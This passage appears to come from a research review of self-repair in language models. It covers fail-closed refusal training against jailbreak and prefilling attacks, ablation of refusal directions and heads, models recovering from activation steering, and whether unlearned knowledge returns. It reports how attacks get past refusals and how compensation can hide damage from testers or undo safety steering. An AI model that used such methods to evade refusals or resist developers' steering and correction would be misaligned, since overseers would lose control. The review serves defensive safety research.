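| Recovering after a harmful start (RT) | 11.1% | 96.8% | 58.8% | 1 |
| Resisting changes to the input's vectors (CAT) | 4.5% | 94.7% | 46.4% | 11 |
| Resisting changes to internal activations (LAT) | 2.1% | 94.0% | 61.2% | 11 |
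| Refusing without one direction (DeepRefusal) | 3.3% | 94.2% | 59.6% | 1 |
| Fail-closed training | 1.6% | 97.5% | 79.6% | 2 |

Fail-closed training lowered attack success more than LAT did, but the difference is not statistically significant. The stronger result is that it gave similar protection while refusing fewer harmless requests. Models trained this way complied with 88.5% of harmless requests, averaged over the two kinds, compared with 77.6% for LAT and 95.4% for the original models.

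That average does not show most of the decline, which was on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Llama2-7B answered 72% of these before the training and 46% after. The test had only 50 such requests, so the figures for single models are imprecise. Other abilities declined only slightly. Average accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 62.9%, and the score for longer conversations fell from 6.6 to 6.3 out of 10.

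Protection also varied between models and attacks. One attack still succeeded 21.5% of the time against Gemma2-9B, down from 82%. In a test that allowed up to 7,200 attempts per request, with random changes to the prompt, the success rate fell from 98% to 14% for Llama2-7B and from 82% to 12% for Gemma2-2B. Two of the other training methods did slightly better on Gemma2-2B in this test.

A different kind of attack controls the beginning of the model's answer. Fail-closed training reduced the average success of such attacks from 49.6% to 21.7%, but they still succeeded at least 83.5% of the time against Llama3-8B, which had the lowest attack success rate in the main test (0.5%). Any extra ways of refusing that Llama3-8B had learned mostly failed once an attacker controlled how its answer began.

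Coalson and Hong also searched the finished models for a new refusal direction. In Llama3-8B, removing the one they found led to harmful answers on 17% of requests, compared with only 1% when all ten of the earlier directions were removed. Before the training, removing a single direction had led to harmful answers on 93% of requests, so the model had become far less dependent on a single direction, but ten rounds had not eliminated the weakness.

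For a newer model, Granite-4.1-8B (2026), fail-closed training reduced average attack success from 46.0% to 1.9%. DeepRefusal reduced it to 0.7%, but the DeepRefusal version answered only 38% of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, while the fail-closed version answered all of them.

None of the tested models was trained to reason at length before answering. Coalson and Hong warn that reasoning models may refuse through different mechanisms, and that their method might not apply directly to those mechanisms. Three of the six main attacks adapted their prompts to each trained model, but all six were existing methods. The results therefore do not show how well the training would withstand an attacker who knew about the extra refusal directions and tried to suppress them together.

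## When compensation works against testing and correction

Backups would be useful behind a model's refusals, although the evidence for them there is weak. But self-repair preserves behaviour whether or not it is wanted, so it can hide a component's role when a developer tests what causes a behaviour, and partly undo attempts to push the model away from that behaviour or remove it.

### Two paths to the same answer

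Wang and colleagues imagined a model in which either of two identical circuits, A and B, was enough to give the right answer. If the answer is instead unwanted, a tester who disables only A, then only B, sees no change either time and concludes that neither matters, even though disabling both at once would have stopped the answer.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares this either-or arrangement with two others, one in which the model needs both paths and one in which the two paths' contributions add up. The table shows the output in each case.

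| Working paths | Either is enough | Both are needed | Contributions add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only one | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most circuit searches use a removal test, or noising, which starts from a normal run and replaces activations with those from a run on an altered prompt. Removing one of two working paths lowers the output in the second and third arrangements but not in the first. A restoration test, or denoising, starts from a run on the altered prompt and puts normal activations back. Restoring one path when neither works raises the output in the first and third arrangements but not in the second.

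When either of two connections is enough on its own, the result of a removal test depends on the search method. A greedy search discards any connection whose removal makes no difference, so it discards whichever of the two it tries first and keeps the other, which has then become essential. Searches that estimate the effect of every removal from gradients in the intact model find neither connection, which is roughly what one would expect from Gong and colleagues' proof about dormant backups.

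The greedy search returns a circuit that can do the task alone. If other paths can also do the task, a developer who wants to stop the behaviour has to disable all of them, and the search has found only one. Disabling one path is enough when the model needs them all.

Chen and colleagues propose running both tests. If only the restoration test finds a connection, it belongs to an either-or arrangement. If only the removal test finds it, the arrangement needs both paths. If both tests find it, it contributes additively. This works only if the two searches return about the same number of connections, because if one returns many more, its extra connections are put in the wrong category.

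They tried this in GPT-2 small with three search methods and three tasks, including the name task. Deleting a circuit found with both tests damaged the model more than deleting an equally large circuit found by removal alone. Using both tests also made repeated searches find more similar circuits. On the name task, with one search method and circuits of 1,000 connections, two circuits found by removal alone differed in about 90 more connections on average than two found with both tests.

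In the name task, the either-or connections came almost entirely from components with the same function, as one would expect of backups. When run alone, the new circuits reproduced the model's behaviour no better than the old ones, and Chen and colleagues accept that their contribution is mostly theoretical. But deleting the new circuits did more damage than deleting the old ones, which is more relevant to someone trying to disable a behaviour.

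### Components that look harmless one at a time

The same problem can affect a whole group of components. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained tiny transformers, with four layers of four heads each, to sort lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on longer lists. Ye ranked the components twice, by gradient size and by how much ablating each one reduced accuracy. Across ten networks, the correlation between the rankings averaged only 0.27. On the easier task of reversing a list, it was 0.72.

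Some components with large gradients seemed to matter little. Ablating one of them lowered sorting accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but ablating all such components in a network together lowered it by 43.8. Ye concludes that these components compensate for one another.

Ye also reports that the joint damage was 14 times what the individual results predict, but this figure compares the joint damage with the average loss from one component instead of the sum of the losses. Ye put 35 heads in this category across the ten networks, an average of 3.5 per network. At 3.1 points each, their losses would add up to about 11 points, so the joint damage was probably nearer four times the prediction. The joint damage also varied widely between networks. In one, ablating the components singly raised accuracy by half a point on average, but ablating them together reduced it from 73% to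 zero. In another, the average loss was 9 points for one component and only 14 for all of them.

Some of the extra damage may not come from compensation. Ye counted a list as correct only if every number was in the right place, so several slight disturbances could together ruin an answer that would have survived any one of them. The experiment still shows that ablating components one at a time can badly underestimate their combined effect. It also suggests that the large gradients were less misleading than Ye's label of "bloats" implies, because the components mattered as a group.

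### Compensation inside a single attention head

Self-repair can even happen inside one head, before any later component responds. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so lowering one raises the others. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example with three positions in the text:

| Scores removed | Attention weights | Values | Output |
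|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| First | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |

The first two positions hold the same information, so the head can get it from either. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad of two soldiers, an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The prisoner would die even if one soldier didn't shoot, so testing the soldiers one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither was responsible.

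Gradients fail here for the same reason. Let s be the attention weights, and let g be how strongly the model's output depends on each weight. The gradient for the score at position j is then:

gradient for score j = s(j) × sum over other positions k of s(k) × (g(j) − g(k))

In the example, g is 1 for the first two positions and 0 for the third. The gradient for the first score is 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)], which is zero. The second position's term is zero because it carries the same information as the first, and the third's is zero because it has no weight.

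When calculating gradients, Edin and colleagues' correction divides the attention scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax, which spreads the attention weights more evenly. With scores of 5, 5 and 0, the third position gets about 0.3% of the weight. Dividing the scores by 5 raises its share to about 16%, so the gradient reflects the difference between the first position and the third. The full method also ignores rescaling by the normalisation layers and corrects for double counting where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. It achieved the best results at the time on a public benchmark for finding circuits.

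### Whether partial repair changes the ranking

Rushing and Nanda think the problem for circuit searches is less serious than it sounds. A search only has to identify which components belong in the circuit, so the exact size of each effect matters less. A few components usually have far larger effects than the rest. If one head contributes 1 point and most others contribute 0.05, the first head's measured effect after a 70% repair would still be 0.3, six times that of the others.

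They add that repair may be complete, or more than complete, on some narrow kinds of text, and that it differs between components, so a search may wrongly include or exclude components near the cut-off.

The name task is one such narrow kind of text, and Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how much the ranking changes there. They gave GPT-2 small 1,000 pairs of prompts, each consisting of a normal sentence and one with three unrelated names. For every head, they compared two effects on the margin for the right name:

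removal effect = margin on the normal sentence − margin with this head's output from the altered sentence

restoration effect = margin on the altered sentence with this head's normal output − margin on the altered sentence

If a head's contribution did not depend on the rest of the model, the two effects would be equal. For name mover 9.9, the restoration effect was 2.58 points and the removal effect only 0.29. The head ranked first of the 144 heads by restoration and twelfth by removal. Rushing and Nanda's argument holds for this head, since ranking twelfth would still place it in a circuit of 26 heads, the size of the one Wang and colleagues found.

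The restoration and removal rankings agree less closely for the backup heads. The four backups that behave most like name movers ranked 4th to 12th by restoration but 15th to 128th by removal. A search that relied on removal could therefore miss a head that can supply the answer.

Restoration can also miss important heads. The nine heads that detect repeated names or pass on information about them all ranked in the top 26 by removal, but by restoration they ranked between 19th and 139th, with only one in the top 26. Restoring one of these heads on its own does little because the altered sentence has no repeated name to detect, and the heads that would use the information lack the other inputs they need.

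How much the two rankings agree also depends on the altered prompt. In GPT-2 small, their correlation was 0.92 when the altered sentence swapped the two names and 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names, the correlation was only 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 Medium. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the difference between the two effects to warn readers that a head's importance depends on other components.

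Even this difference is not enough to identify a backup. Three of the four backups that behave like name movers, including head 9.0, had almost the same removal effect whether or not the name movers were present. Head 10.2 did behave like a backup, and its removal effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were absent. Head 11.2 went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Researchers still have to remove the name movers to find out which heads respond to their loss.

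Removing more of a model can also do less damage. Ablating the 26 heads of the name circuit lowered the margin by 4.75 points, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads added 1.44 points to the margin when the circuit was intact but reduced it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated. A tester who judged importance only by the damage from ablation would conclude that the 26 heads matter more than all 144.

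Ahmad and colleagues point out that ablation can mislead testers about what a component does as well as how much it matters. For example, a tester who sees a counterweight only in the damaged model may mistake it for a backup.

Searching for backups after removing a known circuit makes the account of that circuit more complete. When Gong and colleagues took an incomplete version of the name circuit and added the heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest, their measure of incompleteness fell from 0.47 to 0.24, so about half of the mismatch with the full model remained.

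Such a search doesn't always find a backup circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in four models. After removing each circuit, the researchers searched the rest of the model again and found almost nothing that could do the same job. They note that a backup might be spread over too many connections for their method to find, or appear only with other kinds of text. The possibility of self-repair is therefore a reason to check the result of an ablation, but it doesn't imply that every component has a replacement.

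### Steering against a model's recovery

Developers can also change a model's behaviour without removing anything, through activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's residual stream while it generates text. This could make a model more honest, for example, if researchers have found a direction that corresponds to honesty. A model that compensates for the added vector would be harder to control this way.

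McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found some recovery of this kind in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, often with recognisable meanings. While a model answered one of 38 questions, such as how to organise a closet, they strengthened an unrelated feature at every token. Another language model split each answer into attempts wherever the steered model openly started again, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100.

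In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while researchers steered it by strengthening a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The second still contained a stray reference to a law of optics, so the steering still had some effect.

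Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and the new attempt was better in about half of these cases, or 3.8% of all answers. The rate was below 1% in four smaller models from the Llama and Gemma families. Because only one large model was tested, its size, architecture or training could explain the difference. The count also excludes answers that returned to the topic without an explicit correction, so recovery overall may be more common.

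McKenzie and colleagues then found 26 features that differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting all of them to zero reduced the share of answers with repeated attempts from 7.4% to 5.5%, so about three-quarters of the repeated attempts remained. The share with a successful correction fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. The researchers do not claim to have found a complete mechanism for monitoring errors.

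Several controls support the main result:

- Without steering, the model never started again in 7,892 answers.
- Disabling random features that were similarly active left successful corrections at 4.2%, no lower than before.
- On 20 new questions, the model corrected itself successfully in 5.0% of answers, and disabling the 26 features reduced this by 30% to 45%.
- Steering with directions derived from Wikipedia text instead of the autoencoder gave a similar rate of successful corrections, 3.6%.

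Two more experiments tested what triggers the recovery. In the first, the researchers gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer and let it continue. It tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those attempts succeeded. Under steering, the figures were 2% to 3% and about half. The off-topic text alone is therefore enough to prompt a correction, and the model does not need to detect that its activations have been changed.

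The second experiment examined how the model stayed on topic after correcting itself while the steering continued. On a separate relevance scale, steered answers averaged 8.7 without an on-topic passage to continue from and 30.4 with one. The text that followed the model's own corrections averaged 54.5, so on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of the correction or some internal mechanism may explain the rest. Selection may also contribute, since the 54.5 comes from episodes in which the correction had succeeded.

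In this recovery, the model corrects itself over many tokens, partly by reading what it has already written, whereas self-repair after an ablation happens silently within the computation of one token. The model also recovers while the disturbance continues, unlike the mice in the laser experiment.

For developers, 3.8% is low, but it can rise. When McKenzie and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track after going off-topic, it started again in 31.7% of answers and improved in 14.8%. Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also made it start again more often, but its new attempts were no more likely to succeed.

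An instruction of this kind could help a model withstand an attacker who has access to its activations, but it could equally interfere with a developer who is steering the model for safety. McKenzie and colleagues stress that the model cannot tell the two apart, since both add a vector to its activations. They only steered models towards irrelevant topics, and did not test whether models would also recover from steering towards honesty or away from harmful content. Such steering might be harder to notice in the text because it need not take the answer off-topic.

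### Removing unwanted components

If compensation were strong enough, disabling the components behind an unwanted behaviour would achieve little. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility in a study of models that write out their reasoning before answering. They trained a simple classifier to estimate from a model's activations how likely the model was to refuse. In several poorly protected models, the estimate stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer.

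Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads that suppress refusal. Before any correction, two of the models they studied gave harmful answers to about 32% of the requests in one test. Ablating about 3% of the heads brought the share of harmful answers below 10%.

The researchers name self-repair as one of the limits on correcting models by ablation, but they did not measure it. Compensation evidently did not cancel the benefit of ablation here, probably because the signal for refusal was already present and the model could refuse once the heads opposing it were removed. The researchers also warn that ablating many more heads could make the generated text incoherent, which limits how many a developer could remove if other heads did take over the suppression.

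Retraining avoids having to disable heads every time the model runs. Yin and colleagues selected 700 training examples in which the estimated likelihood of refusal fell most between the reasoning and the answer. Training on these examples reduced harmful answers from 32.0% to 5.0% in one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in another. Training on the full set of about 40,000 examples reduced them further, to 2.5% and 1.0%.

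### Whether removed knowledge stays removed

Developers may also want to remove knowledge from a model, such as information that would help someone build a weapon. Unlearning methods are meant to do this by changing the model's weights. If the knowledge reappears, the cause may be self-repair or relearning, which require different tests.

Self-repair happens with the weights fixed, so any knowledge that a model shows after unlearning but before further training must have survived in some form. Relearning happens when further training changes the weights, as when small language models regained ordinary concepts after researchers had deleted the relevant neurons. A model could therefore show none of the unlearned knowledge when tested with its weights fixed, yet regain it after further training.

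Much of the work on durability concerns relearning. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) investigates whether unlearning can be reversed, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) looks for ways to make it withstand retraining. Knowledge that returns after retraining is not evidence that the model's components compensate for one another. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) uses a method closer to the circuit tests above, which swap activations between runs without changing the weights.

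Ahmad and colleagues note that evaluations of unlearning also rely on ablation to judge what a component contributes, so these evaluations have the same weakness as other ablation tests. If a tester ablates the component that used to supply a fact and nothing changes, the fact may be gone, or another component may now be supplying it.

*Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) describes knowledge returning in a way that fits neither category neatly. Researchers edited small language models to remove a fact about the Eiffel Tower, then removed two unrelated concepts one after the other. They scored how badly the model predicted the fact, with 0 meaning certainty and higher scores meaning a lower probability. The table shows the results for Qwen2-0.5B, with each score converted to a probability.

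| Stage | Prediction error | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any edits | 0.05 | 95% |
| After removing the fact | 8.91 | 0.01% |
| After the next removal | 5.21 | 0.5% |
| After the one after that | 4.85 | 0.8% |

In Qwen3-0.6B, the error rose to 13.20, then fell to 9.88 after a later removal. A third model, TinyLlama-1.1B, could barely produce the fact before any removal, so it was little use as a test.

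The later edits changed the weights, so this was not self-repair within a fixed model, although the edits were not meant to reteach the fact. The researchers suggest that the links between concepts that cause an edit to damage related knowledge can also let later edits partly restore what an earlier one erased.

The return was small. Even after the last edit, the fact's probability in Qwen2-0.5B was less than a hundredth of its original value. The fact was also harmless and the models were tiny, so the result does not establish that dangerous knowledge would return in a large model. It does show that a successful test of unlearning applies only to the version of the model that was tested. A developer who keeps editing the model would have to repeat the test after each change, even one unrelated to the removed knowledge.

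## What relying on a backup would require

A developer who counts on self-repair to protect a safety behaviour is treating it as a backup system, like the second flight computer in an aircraft. An engineer would expect such a backup to meet five conditions:

1. Coverage: it responds to the failures that matter.
2. Sufficiency: it restores enough of the function to keep the system safe.
3. Independence: whatever disables the primary system does not disable the backup too.
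4. Durability: it still works after later changes to the system.
5. Visibility: operators can tell when the system is running on its backup.

Self-repair meets the conditions of coverage and sufficiency only in some cases. GPT-2 small has backups for its name movers but not for the S-inhibition heads that direct them, and *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* found almost no backups for the circuits it examined. The share of the loss that models restore varies across models, heads and even individual tokens, so a good average does not guarantee that a safeguard will work on the next harmful request.

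### How a shared cause defeats a backup

Suppose a model's main refusal mechanism fails on 1% of harmful requests, and its backup would also fail on 1%. If the two fail independently, both fail on 1% of 1% of harmful requests, or 0.01%.

Now suppose that some failures have a cause that disables both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. With p for the failure rate of each mechanism and β for the share of its failures that have a common cause:

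both fail = βp + [(1 − β) × p]²

If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the pair's failure rate is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%. This is about 11 times the rate with independent failures. The table also shows the result of adding a third mechanism with the same failure rate and common cause.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two mechanisms both fail | Three mechanisms all fail |
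|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

The third mechanism makes a complete failure 100 times rarer if the mechanisms fail independently. It hardly helps if a tenth of the failures have a common cause, because that cause then accounts for almost all complete failures.

This calculation also assumes that failures happen by accident and at a steady rate. Someone trying to jailbreak a model searches for prompts that get past every mechanism at once, so a weakness the mechanisms share could matter a great deal under attack even if it rarely matters in ordinary use.

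### Programs written separately that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem with N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and the system uses the answer that most versions give. Predictions of its reliability often assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

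Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After a program passed 200 random test cases, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its 241 outputs for each case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

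The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of those. By chance, the two should have had less than one failure in common.

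Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students argued that the experiment lacked a rigorous development process and adequate testing, and that its task was too small to allow much diversity. They said better methods would have removed most of the faults before the final tests.

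Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates, although one of those experiments may have used harder test cases. They found no evidence that the UCLA researchers had tested for statistical independence. They also pointed out that two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. Coincident failures matter even when the faults differ, so counting identical faults is not enough.

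One critic argued that voting produces a wrong answer only if the failing programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed, since otherwise a program that always aborted would count as perfectly reliable. The critic's argument is stronger for refusals, because a model can safely refuse when two safety checks disagree, although it will then turn away some harmless requests.

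A group led by David Eckhardt of NASA later did a similar analysis of 20 programs from four universities, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. They too found that the failures were not independent.

Majority voting still helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The average failure rate fell from about 700 per million cases for one program to about 40 for a vote among three. If the programs had failed independently, it would have fallen to about one.

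Testing cannot settle whether extremely rare failures are independent. US aviation rules effectively allow critical systems no more than one failure per billion hours, and a thousand copies of a system would have to run for 114 years to accumulate that many hours. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at this level of reliability.

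### Programs written by AI models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and the original specification. They obtained 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages from a variety of agents and models. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

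Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but this average is misleading. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, so the other 5,452 must have failed about 416 times each on average, more than the average single program. Voting removed faults that only one program in a group had, but not faults that affected two of them on the same inputs.

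In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), the benefit of voting depended on whether the programs came from different models. The researchers had 12 models solve 224 programming problems, and compared the actual gain in reliability with the gain that independent failures would have given:

share of gain achieved = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) / (reliability expected with independence − average reliability of one program)

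The share was 0.43 for groups of three programs and 0.44 for groups of five. It was below 0.3 when all the programs in a group came from the same model. Changing the programming language or the prompt mattered much less than changing the model.

### Why heads in one model are unlikely to fail independently

Attention heads in the same model have much more in common than Knight and Leveson's programs did. One training run sets all their weights, using the same text and objective, so an input unlike anything in that text may cause problems for many heads at once. The heads also read the same residual stream, so a fault that corrupts it early, such as the loss of the S-inhibition heads, will usually affect both the name movers and their backups.

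Half of the backups that Wang and colleagues found behave much like the original name movers, so an input that makes a name mover fail may well make those backups fail too. The others behave differently, but the programming experiments showed that different faults can still cause failures on the same input.

The backups' response may depend on other parts of the model. Gupta and colleagues hid the output of the name-retrieving heads in Pythia models from selected backup heads, while the rest of the model still received it. The backups' average contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly, whereas it had risen when the researchers ablated the name-retrieving heads completely. So the backups seem to respond to wider changes in the model's computation, and a fault elsewhere could prevent that response.

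None of these studies measured how often a primary head and its backup fail together on ordinary text. The one-tenth share used in the calculation above is therefore only an illustration, and nobody knows the real share for any safety behaviour.

### Why single removals do not predict joint damage

A common cause can damage several components at once, and the joint damage can be larger than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. For the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that this sum is only about half the joint damage.

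The estimate can also be far too high. In *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a 24-layer language model that can run some of its layers twice in a row to improve its predictions. At the highest setting, it repeats layers 7 to 18. They removed what the second run of certain layers added to the residual stream and measured how much the prediction error rose on 1,800 documents. The table gives the increases in thousandths of a nat (a unit of prediction error) per token.

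| Layers whose second run was removed | Sum of individual effects | Joint effect | Joint effect as share of sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8 and 9 | 24.65 | 8.07 | 33% |
| 10, 11 and 12 | 19.79 | 3.61 | 18% |
| 13, 14 and 15 | 8.00 | 1.23 | 15% |
| 16, 17 and 18 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 29% |
| 7, 11 and 15 | 16.32 | 16.49 | 101% |
| 9 and 11 | 14.49 | 16.56 | 114% |
| All 12 | 53.30 | 13.38 | 25% |

Removing the second runs of three adjacent layers had a joint effect of only 15% to 33% of the sum of their separate effects. For layers spaced further apart, the joint effect was close to the sum or slightly above it. Removing the second runs of layers 7, 11 and 15 did more harm than removing all 12 second runs. This may be because the model also trained without any repetition, but never with gaps of this kind. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the model also never trained with only layers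 13 to 15 missing their second runs, and the joint effect there was small.

Perhaps each second run partly adjusts for the one before it, so that removing only one leaves the next layer with the wrong input. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. They caution that a joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects does not by itself show compensation. Showing that would require measuring how later layers change after a removal. The adjacent and spaced groups also contain different layers, so distance may not cause the difference.

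To rely on a backup, a developer has to test combinations of components directly, but there are too many to test them all. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Random samples would probably miss the few combinations that matter most, which is a bigger problem if an attacker is looking for them.

### Whether backups survive changes to the model

Developers often fine-tune a model, store its weights at lower precision or prune parts of it. No published study appears to have identified backups, changed the model for an unrelated purpose and then checked whether those backups still worked.

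Some studies come close to testing whether backups survive further training. Training GPT-2 small further on the name task increased self-repair, as described earlier, but training on the task itself is the most favourable case. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examined whether four versions of a model used the same circuit to keep track of objects described in a text. It concluded that fine-tuning strengthens existing mechanisms, but it studied the circuit that normally performs the task and did not test for backups. Refusal circuits can change considerably during safety training, so developers may have to look for backups again after each round.

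Gupta and colleagues' compression experiments do not settle the question either. They lowered the precision of the name-retrieving heads but left the backup heads at full precision, whereas ordinary compression would usually affect both. Their pruning removed some potential backups, but they did not check which individual backups still worked.

Another of their experiments suggests how much a model could lose if its backups stopped responding. When they removed name-retrieving heads from Pythia-12B and also held the main backup heads and the counterweights at their normal outputs, the margin for the right name fell by 1.02 points, more than the 0.85 the removed heads had contributed. Compression would damage these components differently, so the loss could be smaller or larger.

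### How a backup can hide a loss

A backup can keep a system working so well that nobody notices the primary system has failed. Knight and Leveson describe two systems designed to reveal such failures. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, the signals turned red if two control programs disagreed, so the system failed closed as well as revealing the fault.

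Language models have no built-in alarm of this kind. In one test, Gupta and colleagues stored ten name-retrieving heads in Pythia-410M at low precision, using a deliberately crude method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 points, but the margin for the right name fell by only 0.54. A developer who looked only at the margin would have missed about two-thirds of the damage.

Some of this compensation can also run out, because a counterweight that works only by subtracting less can't help further once it has stopped subtracting. In Pythia-410M, the counterweights normally subtract about 1.1 points, and removing ten name-retrieving heads reduced that to nearly zero. If another head then failed, the counterweights could do little to make up for it.

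Cognitive reserve may hide damage in a similar way. *Interaction between Cognitive Reserve and Biomarkers in Alzheimer Disease* (Carapelle, Mundi and colleagues, 2020) describes a study by Bruandet and colleagues (2008) that followed 670 patients with Alzheimer's disease for more than three years. Patients with medium or high education declined faster than those with low education. The usual explanation is that people with more reserve cope for longer, so their brains are more damaged by the time they have symptoms.

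Reserve can make decline faster by delaying its start, without making the disease worse. Suppose two people have the same disease, and both reach the same low test score ten years after it begins. The one with less reserve starts to decline after two years, and the other after six. The person with more reserve then declines twice as fast, losing the same number of points in four years instead of eight, but has had four more years without symptoms.

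Evidence from brain scans fits this account. Perneczky and colleagues report that patients with dementia who spoke two languages had more brain shrinkage than those who spoke one, which suggests that they could sustain more damage before showing symptoms.

But Perneczky and colleagues also report mixed results on whether education affects the rate of decline in normal ageing. Some studies have linked lower mental ability to faster decline. These findings may be compatible with Bruandet's, because Bruandet's study followed people who already had Alzheimer's disease, and reserve could slow decline before a diagnosis but be exhausted after it.

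Faster decline after diagnosis could have causes other than reserve. If educated people are better at the tests doctors use, they will be diagnosed later even if the disease affects their everyday abilities just as early. They may also have more points to lose, whereas a patient who starts near the bottom of the scale cannot fall much further. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare people's decline from the same stage of brain damage rather than the same stage of symptoms.

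Doctors can look for the disease itself with brain scans or by measuring amyloid and tau in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. Carapelle and colleagues note that the disease process begins more than ten years before the first symptoms. A developer could likewise measure how much the main refusal components contribute to refusing a fixed set of harmful requests, and repeat this after every change to the model. A drop would reveal damage even if the model still refused every request, provided the developer had identified the right components.
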